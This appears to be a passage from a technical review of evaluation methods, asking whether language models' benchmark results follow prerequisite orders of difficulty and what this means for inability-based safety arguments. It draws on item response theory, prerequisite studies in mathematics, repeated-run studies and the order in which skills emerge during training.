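A single ability cannot represent a model that writes excellent code but cannot find security flaws. *Multidimensional* item response models give each language model several abilities, and each task a set of weights for how much it draws on each of them. In the usual version, the pass rate depends on the weighted sum of the abilities minus the difficulty:

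P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^−(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ − b))

This version is *compensatory*, meaning that enough strength in one skill can make up for any weakness in another. If a skill is a prerequisite, strength in other skills cannot make up for lacking it. A simple alternative multiplies a separate probability for each skill, so a very low probability for either one makes success unlikely.

Suppose an attack draws equally on coding and on finding flaws. The compensatory version has weights of 1 and a difficulty of 2, and the multiplied version has a difficulty of 1 for each skill:

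| Language model | Coding | Finding flaws | Pass rate if skills add up | Pass rate if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 1 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| Specialist | 5 | −2 | **73%** | **5%** |

The two versions rank different models as more dangerous. The compensatory version will greatly overrate the specialist if finding flaws is a prerequisite. If good coding can offer another way to succeed, the multiplied version will underestimate the danger. Nearly all fits to AI benchmarks use one ability or a compensatory sum, so a good fit is no evidence that any skill is necessary.

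The choice matters because models with nearly the same total score often succeed at different tasks. Luo and colleagues analysed 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The total scores of two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers, but OpenBuddy did better at putting adjectives in order and Smaug at logical deductions about three objects.

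Luo and colleagues mapped such differences by giving each model and each question a position in a two-dimensional space and subtracting the distance between them from the usual Rasch sum, so a shorter distance meant a higher chance of a correct answer. Questions from one navigation task formed two separate clusters, one containing all 145 questions whose correct answer was "No" and the other all 105 whose correct answer was "Yes".

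Some models may have tended to favour one answer, although the two kinds of question could also differ in content. An experiment with 18 models on four benchmarks suggests that the answer format is part of the cause. The grouping was stronger when the researchers scored answer labels such as A and B than when they scored the full text of each option. Removing the estimated effect of the correct answer's category moved two models hundreds of places in opposite directions in the rankings, even though their totals were within 14 answers of each other.

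A model's bias towards one answer can produce a false violation of the difficulty order. If the correct answer is "Yes" for the easier question and "No" for the harder one, a model that leans towards "No" may fail the first and pass the second without any relevant difference in ability. Testers can guard against this by asking each question in several forms with different correct answers.

### What fits to AI results show

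The largest studies of this kind aim to predict or explain benchmark scores. They show how well a single scale can do this, but most either assume that tasks have an order or don't address whether they do.

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) built the Wide-scale Item Level Dataset (WILD), which records how 65 language models from 26 organisations answered 109,564 questions across 163 tasks. One underlying factor explained almost 70% of the variation in the results, and a statistical check supported up to three factors. They fitted a compensatory model with a general ability and several narrower ones to 55 of the language models, then used it to predict the scores of the other ten, repeating this for 20 random splits. From a new language model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions, they could predict its average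 score on each of 112 other tasks with a typical error of less than seven percentage points.

This is impressive, but it only predicts scores, and average scores are insensitive to whether the curves of different questions cross. In a simpler exercise, Krumdick and colleagues predicted a model's score on a single benchmark from 128 of its questions. The average error was 3.5 percentage points with the Rasch model, in which curves never cross, and 3.4 with the two-parameter model, in which they can. A forecast can be accurate even when the order of questions is wrong, because reversals in one direction cancel out reversals in the other.

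The method also cannot estimate the difficulty of a task that every model in the data fails, since any sufficiently large number would fit. Krumdick and colleagues drop such questions from the fit and predict that new models will fail them too. This is sensible for ordinary benchmarks, but for a threat task it would assume the conclusion of the inability argument. WILD also consists mostly of short tasks with clear answers, and its main analysis leaves out reasoning models.

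Other differences can be important even when the first factor is large. Zheng and Yang chose the number of dimensions by testing predictions on unseen results, and they needed between 8 and 128, depending on the benchmark. Their thousands of models could reveal finer distinctions than the 65 in WILD.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested whether one ability is enough to explain models' benchmark results. They used results on six benchmarks from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and compared six arrangements of underlying abilities. These included one ability for everything, a separate ability for each benchmark, and a *bifactor* arrangement with a general ability plus a specific one for each benchmark. The researchers preferred the bifactor arrangement. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect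 result, it gave the correct one a higher predicted chance of success 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a single ability.

None of the six arrangements of abilities fully accounted for the connections between questions. Some pairs remained related even after the researchers controlled for every ability in the arrangement, which violates local independence. A prerequisite would produce this pattern, but so would a shared answer format or overlapping training data. *AI Cartography* tests the assumptions behind a shared scale and finds that they don't fully hold, but it doesn't test the order of tasks. Its results also make prerequisites harder to identify. If unrelated questions often have leftover connections too, finding few violations of a proposed order between two questions is weaker evidence that one is a prerequisite for the other.

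The general ability in that study rose steadily with a model's parameter count. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in ordinary factor models of benchmark scores is largely a proxy for model size. The thesis proposes a *structured capabilities model* instead, in which size affects several capabilities, and those capabilities and measurement error affect scores. When fitted to results from the same leaderboard, this model no longer produced the dominant factor, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than scaling-law models, which forecast performance from size.

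The structured capabilities model explains and predicts scores but does not test the order of tasks. However, it suggests that model size is a likely common cause of the scores in an orderly results table, so small models with specialised training would test a hierarchy better than another range of general-purpose models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks. Each language model gets one capability score, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The index assumes that a single scale suits every model and benchmark. Because the slopes differ, the curves can cross, so the ranking of benchmarks by difficulty might not hold for every model even if the index fitted perfectly. The index also uses average scores, which don't show whether the same model passed one particular task and failed another.

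A common objection to such scales is that the size of a point is arbitrary. The Rasch formula can be rewritten as P(pass) = u/(u + v), where u = e^θ and v = e^b. Every prediction stays the same, but three models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 now score 1, 2.7 and 7.4. Progress that looks steady on the first scale looks accelerating on the second, and we cannot tell from the pass rates which description is right. This is a serious problem for claims about how fast AI is improving, but it doesn't affect claims about order, because stretching the scale changes neither which of two tasks a given model is more likely to pass nor how many violations occur.

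Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, come closer to stating a hierarchy that results could refute. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of particular fields and understanding other minds. A language model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on levels from 0 to 5 or above. The researchers then tested 15 language models on this collection, called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), and estimated each model's ability on every scale from how its success rate changed with the level of demand.

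In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the second ability is too low. A compensatory sum with equal weights would predict success, because the abilities add up to 9 and the demands to 5. ADeLe's rule therefore treats each demand as a prerequisite, which is the kind of claim an inability argument requires.

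The levels come from the rubrics rather than the models' results, so researchers do not have to choose an order after seeing which models passed which tasks. The rubrics also separate how much work a task involves from how advanced that work is. A model that gets each simple addition right 90% of the time, independently, will get ten in a row right only 35% of the time. Ten additions are therefore harder than one, but the arithmetic is no more advanced, so ADeLe records the difference as *volume* instead of quantitative reasoning.

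Even so, ADeLe assumes an order within each scale, and its main use is prediction. A model's success rate may fall steadily from one level to the next even if the model passes many individual questions above its ability level. Zhou and colleagues also advise against forecasting by simply comparing abilities with demands, because a statistical predictor trained on the demand levels does better. To test the order, researchers could count how often a model passes questions that demand more than its measured ability. They would need to allow for lucky guesses, and ADeLe already rates how easily each answer can be guessed.

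## Whether language models that pass harder questions also pass the easier ones

Language models often answer a maths question correctly but fail other questions on the concepts it depends on. Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, found this by comparing eight models with 18,066 students on 4,118 questions. Students appeared to do this far less often. The study is the most direct check so far of whether prerequisites hold in language models. But its method may exaggerate the contrast with students, and a single attempt per question cannot show whether a model lacked an ability or made a one-off mistake.

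### Prerequisites taken from a curriculum

Cui and colleagues started with the 480 concepts in New York State's mathematics standards and expert judgements of which concepts depend on which. GPT-4.1 mini labelled each question with the concepts needed to solve it, usually only one. Question p counts as a prerequisite of question q if every concept in p is a prerequisite of at least one concept in q. The average question had 16.4 prerequisite questions.

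This rule orders topics but not individual questions, so a tricky word problem that needs only addition can count as a "prerequisite" of a routine multiplication. Cui and colleagues accept that a prerequisite may sometimes be harder than the question that depends on it, but they still think the dependencies that hold for humans should hold for any reliable reasoner. In their example, a model that fails 3 + 3 but answers 3 × 3 correctly has probably relied on memory or surface patterns.

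For each correct answer, the *prerequisite satisfaction ratio* is the share of the question's prerequisites that the model also answered correctly. If a question has 16 prerequisites and the model passes 12, the ratio is 0.75 and there are four violations. The table below gives the ratio pooled over all correct answers, and the share of correct answers with no violations at all. The last column adapts Loevinger's H:

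H = 1 − (1 − satisfaction)/(1 − accuracy)

Overall accuracy stands in here for accuracy on the prerequisite questions, so these values are rough.

| | Accuracy | Satisfaction | Correct answers with every prerequisite | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.217 | 0.299 | 8.2% | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.559 | 0.638 | 12.7% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.716 | 0.790 | 20.8% | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.771 | 0.828 | 27.3% | 0.25 |
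| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.840 | 0.849 | 31.1% | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.849 | 0.862 | 25.4% | 0.09 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.850 | 0.862 | 28.0% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 80B | 0.925 | 0.939 | 48.2% | 0.19 |
| Students | 0.796 | 0.936 | 72.7% | 0.69 |

Cui and colleagues emphasise the fourth column, which shows that even the best model, Qwen3 80B, passed every prerequisite for only 48.2% of its correct answers, compared with 72.7% for students.

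If a model's results on different questions were unrelated, it would pass prerequisites about as often as it passes any other question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes close to this, with a prerequisite satisfaction of 0.849 and an accuracy of 0.840. Students are less accurate than Claude but satisfy many more prerequisites.

In an inability argument, testers reason in the opposite direction, from a failed prerequisite to failure on the harder question. If both questions in a pair are of average difficulty, these figures imply that Claude answers the harder question correctly 79% of the time after failing a prerequisite, compared with 84% overall. For students, the rate falls from 80% overall to 25% after a failed prerequisite. One failed prerequisite is therefore strong evidence that a student will fail the harder question, but very weak evidence that Claude will.

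### Why the contrast with students may be too large

Differences in ability alone can raise the students' satisfaction ratio, but the effect appears to be small. Cui and colleagues divided most of the students into three groups with accuracies of 0.64, 0.80 and 0.89. The accuracy across all students was 0.796, which implies that the remaining top tenth scored about 0.97. If results were independent within each of the four groups, the satisfaction ratio would be about 0.81, far below the students' ratio of 0.936.

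A bigger problem is that each student attempted only some of the questions, and Cui and colleagues do not explain how they counted the rest. Counting unattempted prerequisites as failures would have lowered the students' ratio, so the high ratio suggests that the researchers excluded them. If so, a typical student had fewer than 16 prerequisites to pass for each correct answer, which makes a perfect record easier.

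This could account for the whole gap in the fourth column. Qwen3 80B and the students have almost the same pooled satisfaction, 0.939 and 0.936, so violations are about equally common in both. Suppose each correct answer from a student had only five prerequisites, and the student passed each of them 93.6% of the time, independently. The student would then pass all five in 72% of cases, exactly four in 25% and exactly three in 3.4%. The published shares for the corresponding ranges are 72.7%, 23.7% and 3.2%. Short lists would therefore be enough to produce the result, though this match doesn't prove that the students' lists were short.

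Shorter lists do not by themselves raise the *pooled* ratio, so the students' H of 0.69 needs another explanation. Students may follow the prerequisite order more closely than models do. The prerequisite questions may also be easier than average for students but not for models. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing pass rates on the same prerequisite between students who passed the harder question and students who failed it.

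Labelling errors would also make models look less orderly than they are, because wrong labels create false prerequisites. Cui and colleagues checked 400 questions by hand and found that 317 (79.3%) had correct labels. If errors are independent, only about 63% of pairs have two correct labels. On example problems from the standards themselves, GPT-4.1 mini chose the right concept in 72% of the cases where it chose any.

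The results on questions with verified labels suggest that this isn't the main reason for the models' low scores. These questions have an average of 7.7 prerequisites each. The best model passed every prerequisite for 55.7% of its correct answers, compared with 81.6% for students. H rises for four of the eight models, including Claude (from 0.06 to 0.14), and falls for the other four, including GPT-4.1 mini (from 0.08 to 0.02). These H values are especially rough, because the accuracies listed for the verified questions match those for the full set to within 0.001 and may not have been recalculated.

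Slips remain a plausible explanation for many of the models' violations. Each model was run once, and the open models used a setting that adds randomness to their answers. A model that could do every question but slipped on 7.5% of them would match Qwen3 80B's accuracy, but it would get all 16 prerequisites right only 29% of the time, compared with 48.2% for Qwen3 80B. The violations can therefore occur without any missing ability. But students slip too, so slips alone would not explain why the students' failures fit the prerequisite order so much better.

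Cui and colleagues also tried giving models the prerequisite knowledge directly. They placed three worked examples before each of 1,417 questions and varied how they chose the examples. Examples of prerequisites changed accuracy by −0.56 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B, +0.70 for Qwen2.5 32B and +0.50 for Qwen3 80B, a net change of seven to ten questions. Examples on the same concept or with similar wording helped more, and random examples often did as well as examples of prerequisites.

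The researchers conclude that models benefit from matching patterns in the examples and not from prerequisite knowledge. But a model that can already multiply gains little from seeing another example of multiplication, whether or not the target question requires multiplication. The experiment would be more informative if it used only questions whose prerequisites the model had repeatedly failed.

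### Whether models share an order of their own

Language models might have a consistent order of tasks that differs from the human curriculum. Cui and colleagues reasoned that a stronger model should then solve nearly everything that a weaker one solves. Suppose there are N questions, of which the stronger model solves s, the weaker model solves w, and both solve b. The share of the weaker model's solved set that the stronger model also solves is b/w. Unrelated solved sets would give a share of s/N on average, so Cui and colleagues rescale the result to make 0 the chance level and 1 perfect nesting:

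normalised overlap = (b/w − s/N)/(1 − s/N)

This is Loevinger's H for a pair of tasks, with models and tasks exchanged. A "violation" is now a question that the weaker model solves and the stronger model fails. There are w − b of these, and independence predicts w(1 − s/N). Therefore

H = 1 − (w − b)/[w(1 − s/N)] = 1 − (1 − b/w)/(1 − s/N) = (b/w − s/N)/(1 − s/N)

H between two tasks measures whether the models that pass the harder task also pass the easier one. After the exchange, H compares two models and measures whether the same questions are hard for both. Two models can have a low overlap without violating any prerequisite, for example if one has learned more geometry and the other more algebra. They can also have a high overlap when no question depends on any other.

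The two closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini, had a normalised overlap of only 0.38, even though GPT-4.1 mini solved about 91% of the questions that Claude solved. It failed about 320 of Claude's solved questions, compared with about 520 expected by chance. By Mokken's rules of thumb, 0.38 would indicate a weak scale.

Slips alone could produce this figure. Suppose two models could answer exactly the same 93.5% of the questions, and each slipped independently on 9.6% of those. They would have nearly the same accuracies as Claude and GPT-4.1 mini, and a normalised overlap of 0.38.

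Cui and colleagues report nearly perfect overlap among students, but they compared groups instead of individuals. They counted a question as solved by a group if the group's average accuracy on it exceeded 50%. Averaging over thousands of students removes the effects of both slips and individual gaps in knowledge. A violation would require most students in a weaker group to pass a question that most students in a stronger group fail, which is rare on any sensible test. A single run of one model isn't averaged this way, so slips and gaps can produce violations. A fairer comparison would use pairs of individual students who had attempted the same questions.

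The overlap between models may also reflect their training data. Overlap was higher among the open models than among the closed models or between the two groups, and Cui and colleagues suggest that open models share much of their training text. If so, even a high overlap would not be evidence that a model with different training must follow the same order.

*Reversal Is Structural*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, also applied knowledge space theory to language models. It found that models trained further on solutions to maths problems lost some rare skills that have many prerequisites, even as their success on single attempts rose. Losing an advanced skill while keeping its prerequisites does not violate a hierarchy.

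### Matched pairs and the baseline problem

Two years earlier, Yang and colleagues tried a simpler design in ConsisEval, which pairs each easier problem with a harder one that needs the same steps and more. Their *consistency score* is the chance that a model solves the easier problem given that it solved the harder one. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score, 92.2%.

As in the study by Cui and colleagues, the baseline for this score is the model's accuracy, here on the easier problems.

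| Model and subject | Accuracy, harder | Accuracy, easier | Consistency | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, maths | 92.8% | 96.2% | 96.8% | 0.16 |
| Claude 3 Opus, maths | 93.7% | 96.5% | 96.6% | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 70B, maths | 80.8% | 94.9% | 96.9% | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 7B, code | 10.2% | 14.9% | 63.1% | 0.57 |

GPT-4 Turbo solved 96.2% of the easier maths problems. Its consistency, the success rate on easier problems whose harder partner it also solved, was 96.8%, only 0.6 percentage points higher, so it is almost entirely due to high accuracy. With so few failures on easier problems, the data provide little evidence about whether those failures occur mainly when the model also fails the harder problem.

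Llama 2 7B's chance of solving the easier code problem in a pair rose from 14.9% to 63.1% when it had solved the harder one. Its consistency still looks poor, because it failed the easier problem in 37% of those cases. The increase is strong evidence that the two results are related, but not that one problem requires the other. Each pair shares a topic and much of its wording, so familiarity with the topic could help with both.

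Yang and colleagues accounted for the baseline problem with a *relative consistency score*, which measures how far a model's consistency lies between a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit is easy accuracy, as in H, but the upper limit is below 100%. They estimated it as the consistency a model would have if its success rates stayed the same but were matched as favourably as possible across pairs. For GPT-4 Turbo on code, easy accuracy was 85.5% and the upper limit was 93.0%, so its actual consistency of 88.1% gave a relative score of about 35%. Llama 2 70B was less consistent, at 74.7%, but had a much higher relative score of 81.5%.

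The upper limit is below 100% because the calculation treats every failed attempt as a failure of consistency. Yang and colleagues estimated a success rate for each problem from repeated samples, then combined them:

consistency = Σ P(easier) × P(harder)/Σ P(harder)

Suppose a model solves an easier problem on 60% of attempts and the harder problem paired with it on 30%. This pair alone would have a consistency of 60%, even though the model can do the easier problem. The score therefore measures how reliably the model succeeds on a single attempt, but showing that a model is unable to solve a problem requires evidence about whether it can succeed at all.

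The underlying samples could answer this second question. Yang and colleagues drew 20 answers per problem from Llama 2 7B. If the model solved a harder problem several times but failed its easier partner in all 20 attempts, the failures were probably not ordinary slips, because even a model with a 20% chance of solving the easier problem on each attempt would fail all 20 only about 1% of the time. The published averages do not separate such cases from ordinary unreliability.

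The mistakes Yang and colleagues describe look more like slips than missing abilities. In problems where GPT-4 did better on the harder version, it used Thursday's dancing time after correctly deciding to use Tuesday's, mistook the cost of travel for the cost of tickets, started counting days from 1 instead of 0, and made an arithmetic error while solving an equation. A model that makes such mistakes can still have every skill the easier problem requires.

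### Memorised answers

A model can also pass the harder question because it has memorised the answer. In ConsisEval, memorisation probably hides violations more often than it creates them, because the easier problems come from public datasets and models are more likely to have seen them in training than the newly written harder ones. Memorising the easier answers raises a model's consistency even if it lacks the prerequisite ability.

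Ko, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning*, found signs that memory can also create violations of this pattern. They had GPT-4 Turbo break 91 complex questions on college-level mathematics and science into 359 questions about procedures and 1,121 about basic facts and concepts. GPT-4 Turbo also graded the models' answers from 1 to 5.

Their *backward discrepancy* measures how much better a model does on the complex questions than on a simpler question that supports them. If the complex questions average 4.8 and the simpler one scores 3, the discrepancy is (4.8 − 3)/4 = 0.45. Negative values count as zero, and the average includes only cases where the complex questions score above 4.

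Average backward discrepancy fell by 67%, from 0.134 for Llama 2 7B, the weakest model tested, to 0.044 for Llama 3 70B, the strongest. Stronger models may follow the difficulty order more closely, or they may just make fewer mistakes of every kind. The average shortfall from a perfect score fell even more, by 81%, so the drop in backward discrepancy is not evidence of a stricter order.

The average can also be low when individual reversals are large. Llama 3 8B had an average of 0.075, but about 23% of the simpler questions scored lower than the questions built on them, typically by 1.3 points on the five-point scale.

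To look for memorisation, Ko and colleagues used the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of its own answer. They took the least likely fifth of the word fragments and averaged how surprising the model found them. Text seen in training should contain few surprises. Answers to complex questions were more surprising on average, which suggests that models relied less on memory for them. But in the larger models, the answers that looked most memorised tended to show backward discrepancy, while those that looked least memorised tended to show the opposite, with better scores on the simpler questions. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two groups, but the definition and conclusions support this reading.)

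Their examples show how this could happen. In one case, Llama 3 70B recalled a complex formula correctly but failed to apply it. In another, both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 70B explained why continued fractions are important for describing tangles, a topic in knot theory, but could not describe how to build the tangle for a given number. An explanation is easier to memorise than a calculation because many texts repeat the same explanation, while the steps of a calculation change with the numbers.

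The measure of memorisation is indirect, since a model may also assign high probability to an answer it has confidently worked out. Some of these cases may also not be violations. Someone can explain why a construction matters without being able to carry it out. Ko and colleagues required the simpler questions to cover all the background for a complex one, but they did not require each simpler question to be necessary. A model may therefore miss one without lacking anything it needed for the complex question.

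In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence about memory. They made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that each became trivial, and the models they studied include reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

In one original problem, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, but proving this takes some ingenuity. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can meet in pairs until all the chameleons are maroon.

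Every model did worse on the easy versions than on the originals. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 93.8% of the originals but only 62.9% of the easy versions, and OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6% and 74.2%, respectively. These gaps mean that Gemini must have solved at least 30 originals whose easy versions it failed, and o3 at least 13.

Malek and colleagues then rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles, giving each a new setting but keeping its logic. In one, chameleons became fans of three football clubs.

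| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All the models did better after the rewording, so some of their failures on the easy versions were slips caused by resemblance to a famous puzzle. Of o1's 97 answers to the easy versions, 22 were wrong and nearly reproduced the solution to the original puzzle. Running the same prompt again might not reveal this kind of slip, because the misleading wording is still there.

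Safety tests can have the same flaw. If a hacking exercise closely resembles a published one but needs a different solution, a capable model may keep trying the published solution and fail. When a model fails a proxy task, testers should therefore repeat the task in unfamiliar wording before concluding that the model lacks the ability. They also should not assume that an easier task is a prerequisite for a harder one. Pairing off the chameleons, for example, is easier than proving that they cannot all match, but it is not a step in the proof.

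Shortcuts may have a similar effect when the tested skills really are part of the larger task. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) compared models' predictions about physical scenes with their results on five diagnostic subtests of perception and physics. On two of its benchmarks, most correct predictions came from cases where the model passed only three or four of the five subtests. The study attributes this to shortcuts. Another possible explanation is that the subtests make demands that the original question does not, as Hu and Frank found with more demanding test formats.

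### Easy for people, hard for models

Much of the evidence that models fail easy tasks measures difficulty by how hard tasks are for humans, which is an even poorer proxy for a prerequisite order. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text transformations. They estimated difficulty from how hard people expected the questions to be, and asked each question with 15 different wordings.

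Human difficulty predicted the models' average success quite well. But the models made mistakes at every level of difficulty, except that GPT-4 was nearly perfect on easier science questions. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right in any subject, after allowing for guessing in science. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy tasks.

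These findings are weak evidence against prerequisites, because an anagram that people find easy is not necessarily part of a harder one. Wording also accounts for some of the failures. In the introductory example, a model might fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed with "3913 + 92 =". The study did not cover reasoning models.

More recent results on agents, which are models that use tools over several steps, also show no single order. *You Know What I Mean* (Fuchs, Katz and Goldberg, 2026) tested nine agents on 400 conversations between software developers. In each conversation, someone mentions a bug report or code change without naming it, and the agent must find it by searching GitHub, a site for sharing code. The best agent, based on Gemini 3 Flash, solved 67.0%, and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 solved 63.25%.

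Of the tasks, 18.5% were not solved by any agent, so the best agent must have failed 58 tasks that at least one other agent solved. Fuchs and colleagues found no single order of difficulty among the tasks that at least one agent solved, and stronger agents did not consistently solve everything that weaker ones did.

Some of these exceptions may come from limits on elicitation. Each agent could make at most ten tool calls, and the stronger agents failed mostly because they never came across the right item. In a separate test on 280 of the tasks, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate rose from 23% with one call to 74% with 16. An agent that stops searching early may fail a task it could have solved by continuing.

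### What repeated runs reveal

Studies of whether stronger models solve everything that weaker ones do have reached opposite conclusions. *JE-IRT* (2025) compared which questions 112 models solved on ten benchmarks and found that stronger models routinely miss questions that weaker ones answer correctly. *Zipbench* (2026) ran 20 models repeatedly on each benchmark to estimate each model's chance of success on every question, and concluded that stronger models solve every question that weaker models solve, "up to noise".

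Repeated runs could explain part of the disagreement, because they average out slips that a single run would record as failures. *JE-IRT* also covered ten benchmarks together, while *Zipbench* examined each benchmark separately. The evidence in *Zipbench* comes from plots of success rates averaged over questions of similar difficulty. These averages can look orderly even when a strong model always fails some individual questions, and an argument that a model is unable to do something may depend on just one such question.

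*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) shows how repeated runs can help distinguish questions a model consistently gets wrong from those it sometimes answers correctly. The study ran four models several times on 200 questions and examined the 36 hardest. In 61 pairs of a model and a hard question, the model acted consistently across runs, and in 52 of those it was consistently wrong. In 69 other pairs, the model varied its approach, and in 27 of those at least one run succeeded. A single run could have recorded any of those 27 as a failure, even though the model could sometimes find the answer.

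Consistent failure is better evidence of inability, but it can also result from the scoring rule. When the same study accepted answers that only partly matched the reference, consistent behaviour was no longer associated with lower accuracy on the hardest questions. Some answers scored as consistent failures may therefore have been acceptable but in the wrong form.

More capable models may still need repeated testing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that reasoning models are generally more reliable, but reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. A model may therefore acquire a difficult skill while still sometimes failing at simpler ones.

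Some failures on simple tasks persist. In another part of their study, Malek and colleagues asked models to count how often a letter occurs in a paragraph. They set 20 problems at each paragraph length and allowed five attempts at each problem. With paragraphs of at least 150 words, DeepSeek R1 failed all 100 attempts, even though it had solved 87.6% of the famous puzzles. Malek and colleagues suspect the cause is that models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters. OpenAI's o1 solved all 20 problems, so not all reasoning models fail this task. R1's failure also doesn't violate a prerequisite, because solving a logic puzzle does not require counting letters.

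## Whether skills appear in the same order during training

Developers save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, as they train it. Testing these checkpoints may show which of two tasks the model learned first, which can't be determined from a finished model that passes both. A single training run provides checkpoints at many levels of ability, from a network that can barely copy a word to the final product. If a harder task requires a simpler one, no checkpoint should pass the harder task while failing the simpler one.

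Checkpoints from one training run are even less independent than models from one family, and a skill that appears earlier isn't necessarily a prerequisite for one that appears later. But if many separate runs followed the same order, that would at least suggest that the next model will follow it too.

### The implicit curriculum

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed the *implicit curriculum hypothesis*, that language models acquire skills in much the same order during pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text), and learn component skills before the tasks built from them. To test this, they wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, making a noun plural or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" combines producing the "-ing" form with capitalising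 it.

The tasks were run on checkpoints of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families. A task *emerged* at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy on it exceeded a threshold (80% in the main analysis). Copying emerged early in every model. Changing the case of letters, changing word forms and translating single words tended to follow in that order, and harder or composite tasks emerged last.

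For each pair of models, Liu and colleagues calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the tasks emerged in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. The paper's text describes nine models (36 pairs), but its table of correlations contains ten (45 pairs). Leaving out the tenth, Pythia-2.8B, raises the mean only to 0.82. The most persuasive correlation is the 0.87 between Amber and Crystal, because Amber trained mainly on ordinary language and Crystal on a mixture heavy in computer code.

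Composite tasks followed the expected order less consistently. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 it emerged before one component, which the paper calls a weak inversion, and in three it emerged before both, a strong inversion. (The paper does not explain how 38 composite tasks produce 76 cases.) Since a composite is supposed to require both components, both kinds of inversion are violations, which makes the violation rate 22 in 76, or 29%.

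That rate may be too low, because a composite task that never emerges can't be counted as emerging too early. Twelve of the 38 composites require spelling a word backwards, and models usually scored zero on such tasks throughout training. If each composite contributes two of the 76 cases, these twelve account for 24 of the 54 orderly cases, and the violation rate among the other 52 cases is about 42%.

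But some of the violations probably come from the tests. All three strong inversions involve giving a first letter. In the paper's example of the simple version, the model must give the first letter of a sentence, "the cat went up the tree", while the composite versions supply a single word. The simple version may therefore be harder than the same step within a composite. Other composites have a shortcut. In one, the model is asked to reverse a word and give the last letter of the result, which is the first letter of the original word, so it can answer without reversing anything. Liu and colleagues say that the dependencies describe how they built the tasks, not what happens inside a model.

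### How a high correlation can hide a violation

Two models could learn 91 tasks in the same order except that one swaps the easiest and hardest tasks, learning the hardest first and the easiest last. This is the worst possible case for an inability argument, but the rank correlation between the two orders would still be 0.87, higher than the average that Liu and colleagues found.

Smaller reversals are common at these levels of correlation. If there are few ties and emergence times are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.81 means that about one in five pairs of tasks emerges in opposite orders in the two models. The correlation also compares models with each other, not with the proposed hierarchy, so it could be perfect even if every model learned a composite task before its component.

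Ties can make the agreement between models look stronger than it is. Liu and colleagues rank all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last. Suppose two models both fail to learn the same 30 of 90 tasks and learn the other 60 in unrelated orders. Their rank correlation would still be about 0.69, because they agree on which tasks are too hard. Most real threat tasks would also be tied for last, so the data would not show the order in which models learn them.

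### Why the threshold matters

The agreement between models depends heavily on how researchers define emergence. Liu and colleagues compared four rules on their nine main models:

| A task emerges when accuracy reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80%, for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
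| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

They suspect that the relative rules credit weak models with skills the models don't have. If a model's best score on a task is 4%, the skill counts as emerging at 2%, half that score, which the model may reach through one fluke early in training. A task on which the same model eventually scores 90% does not emerge until 45%. The first skill can then appear to come before the second, even though the model never learned it.

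This is a good reason to prefer a fixed threshold, since a safety argument depends on what a model can do, not how close it is to its own ceiling. But relative rules also separate the tasks tied for last place, so part of the drop may be the loss of agreement that came only from those ties. Computing the correlations only on tasks that both models learned would separate the two explanations.

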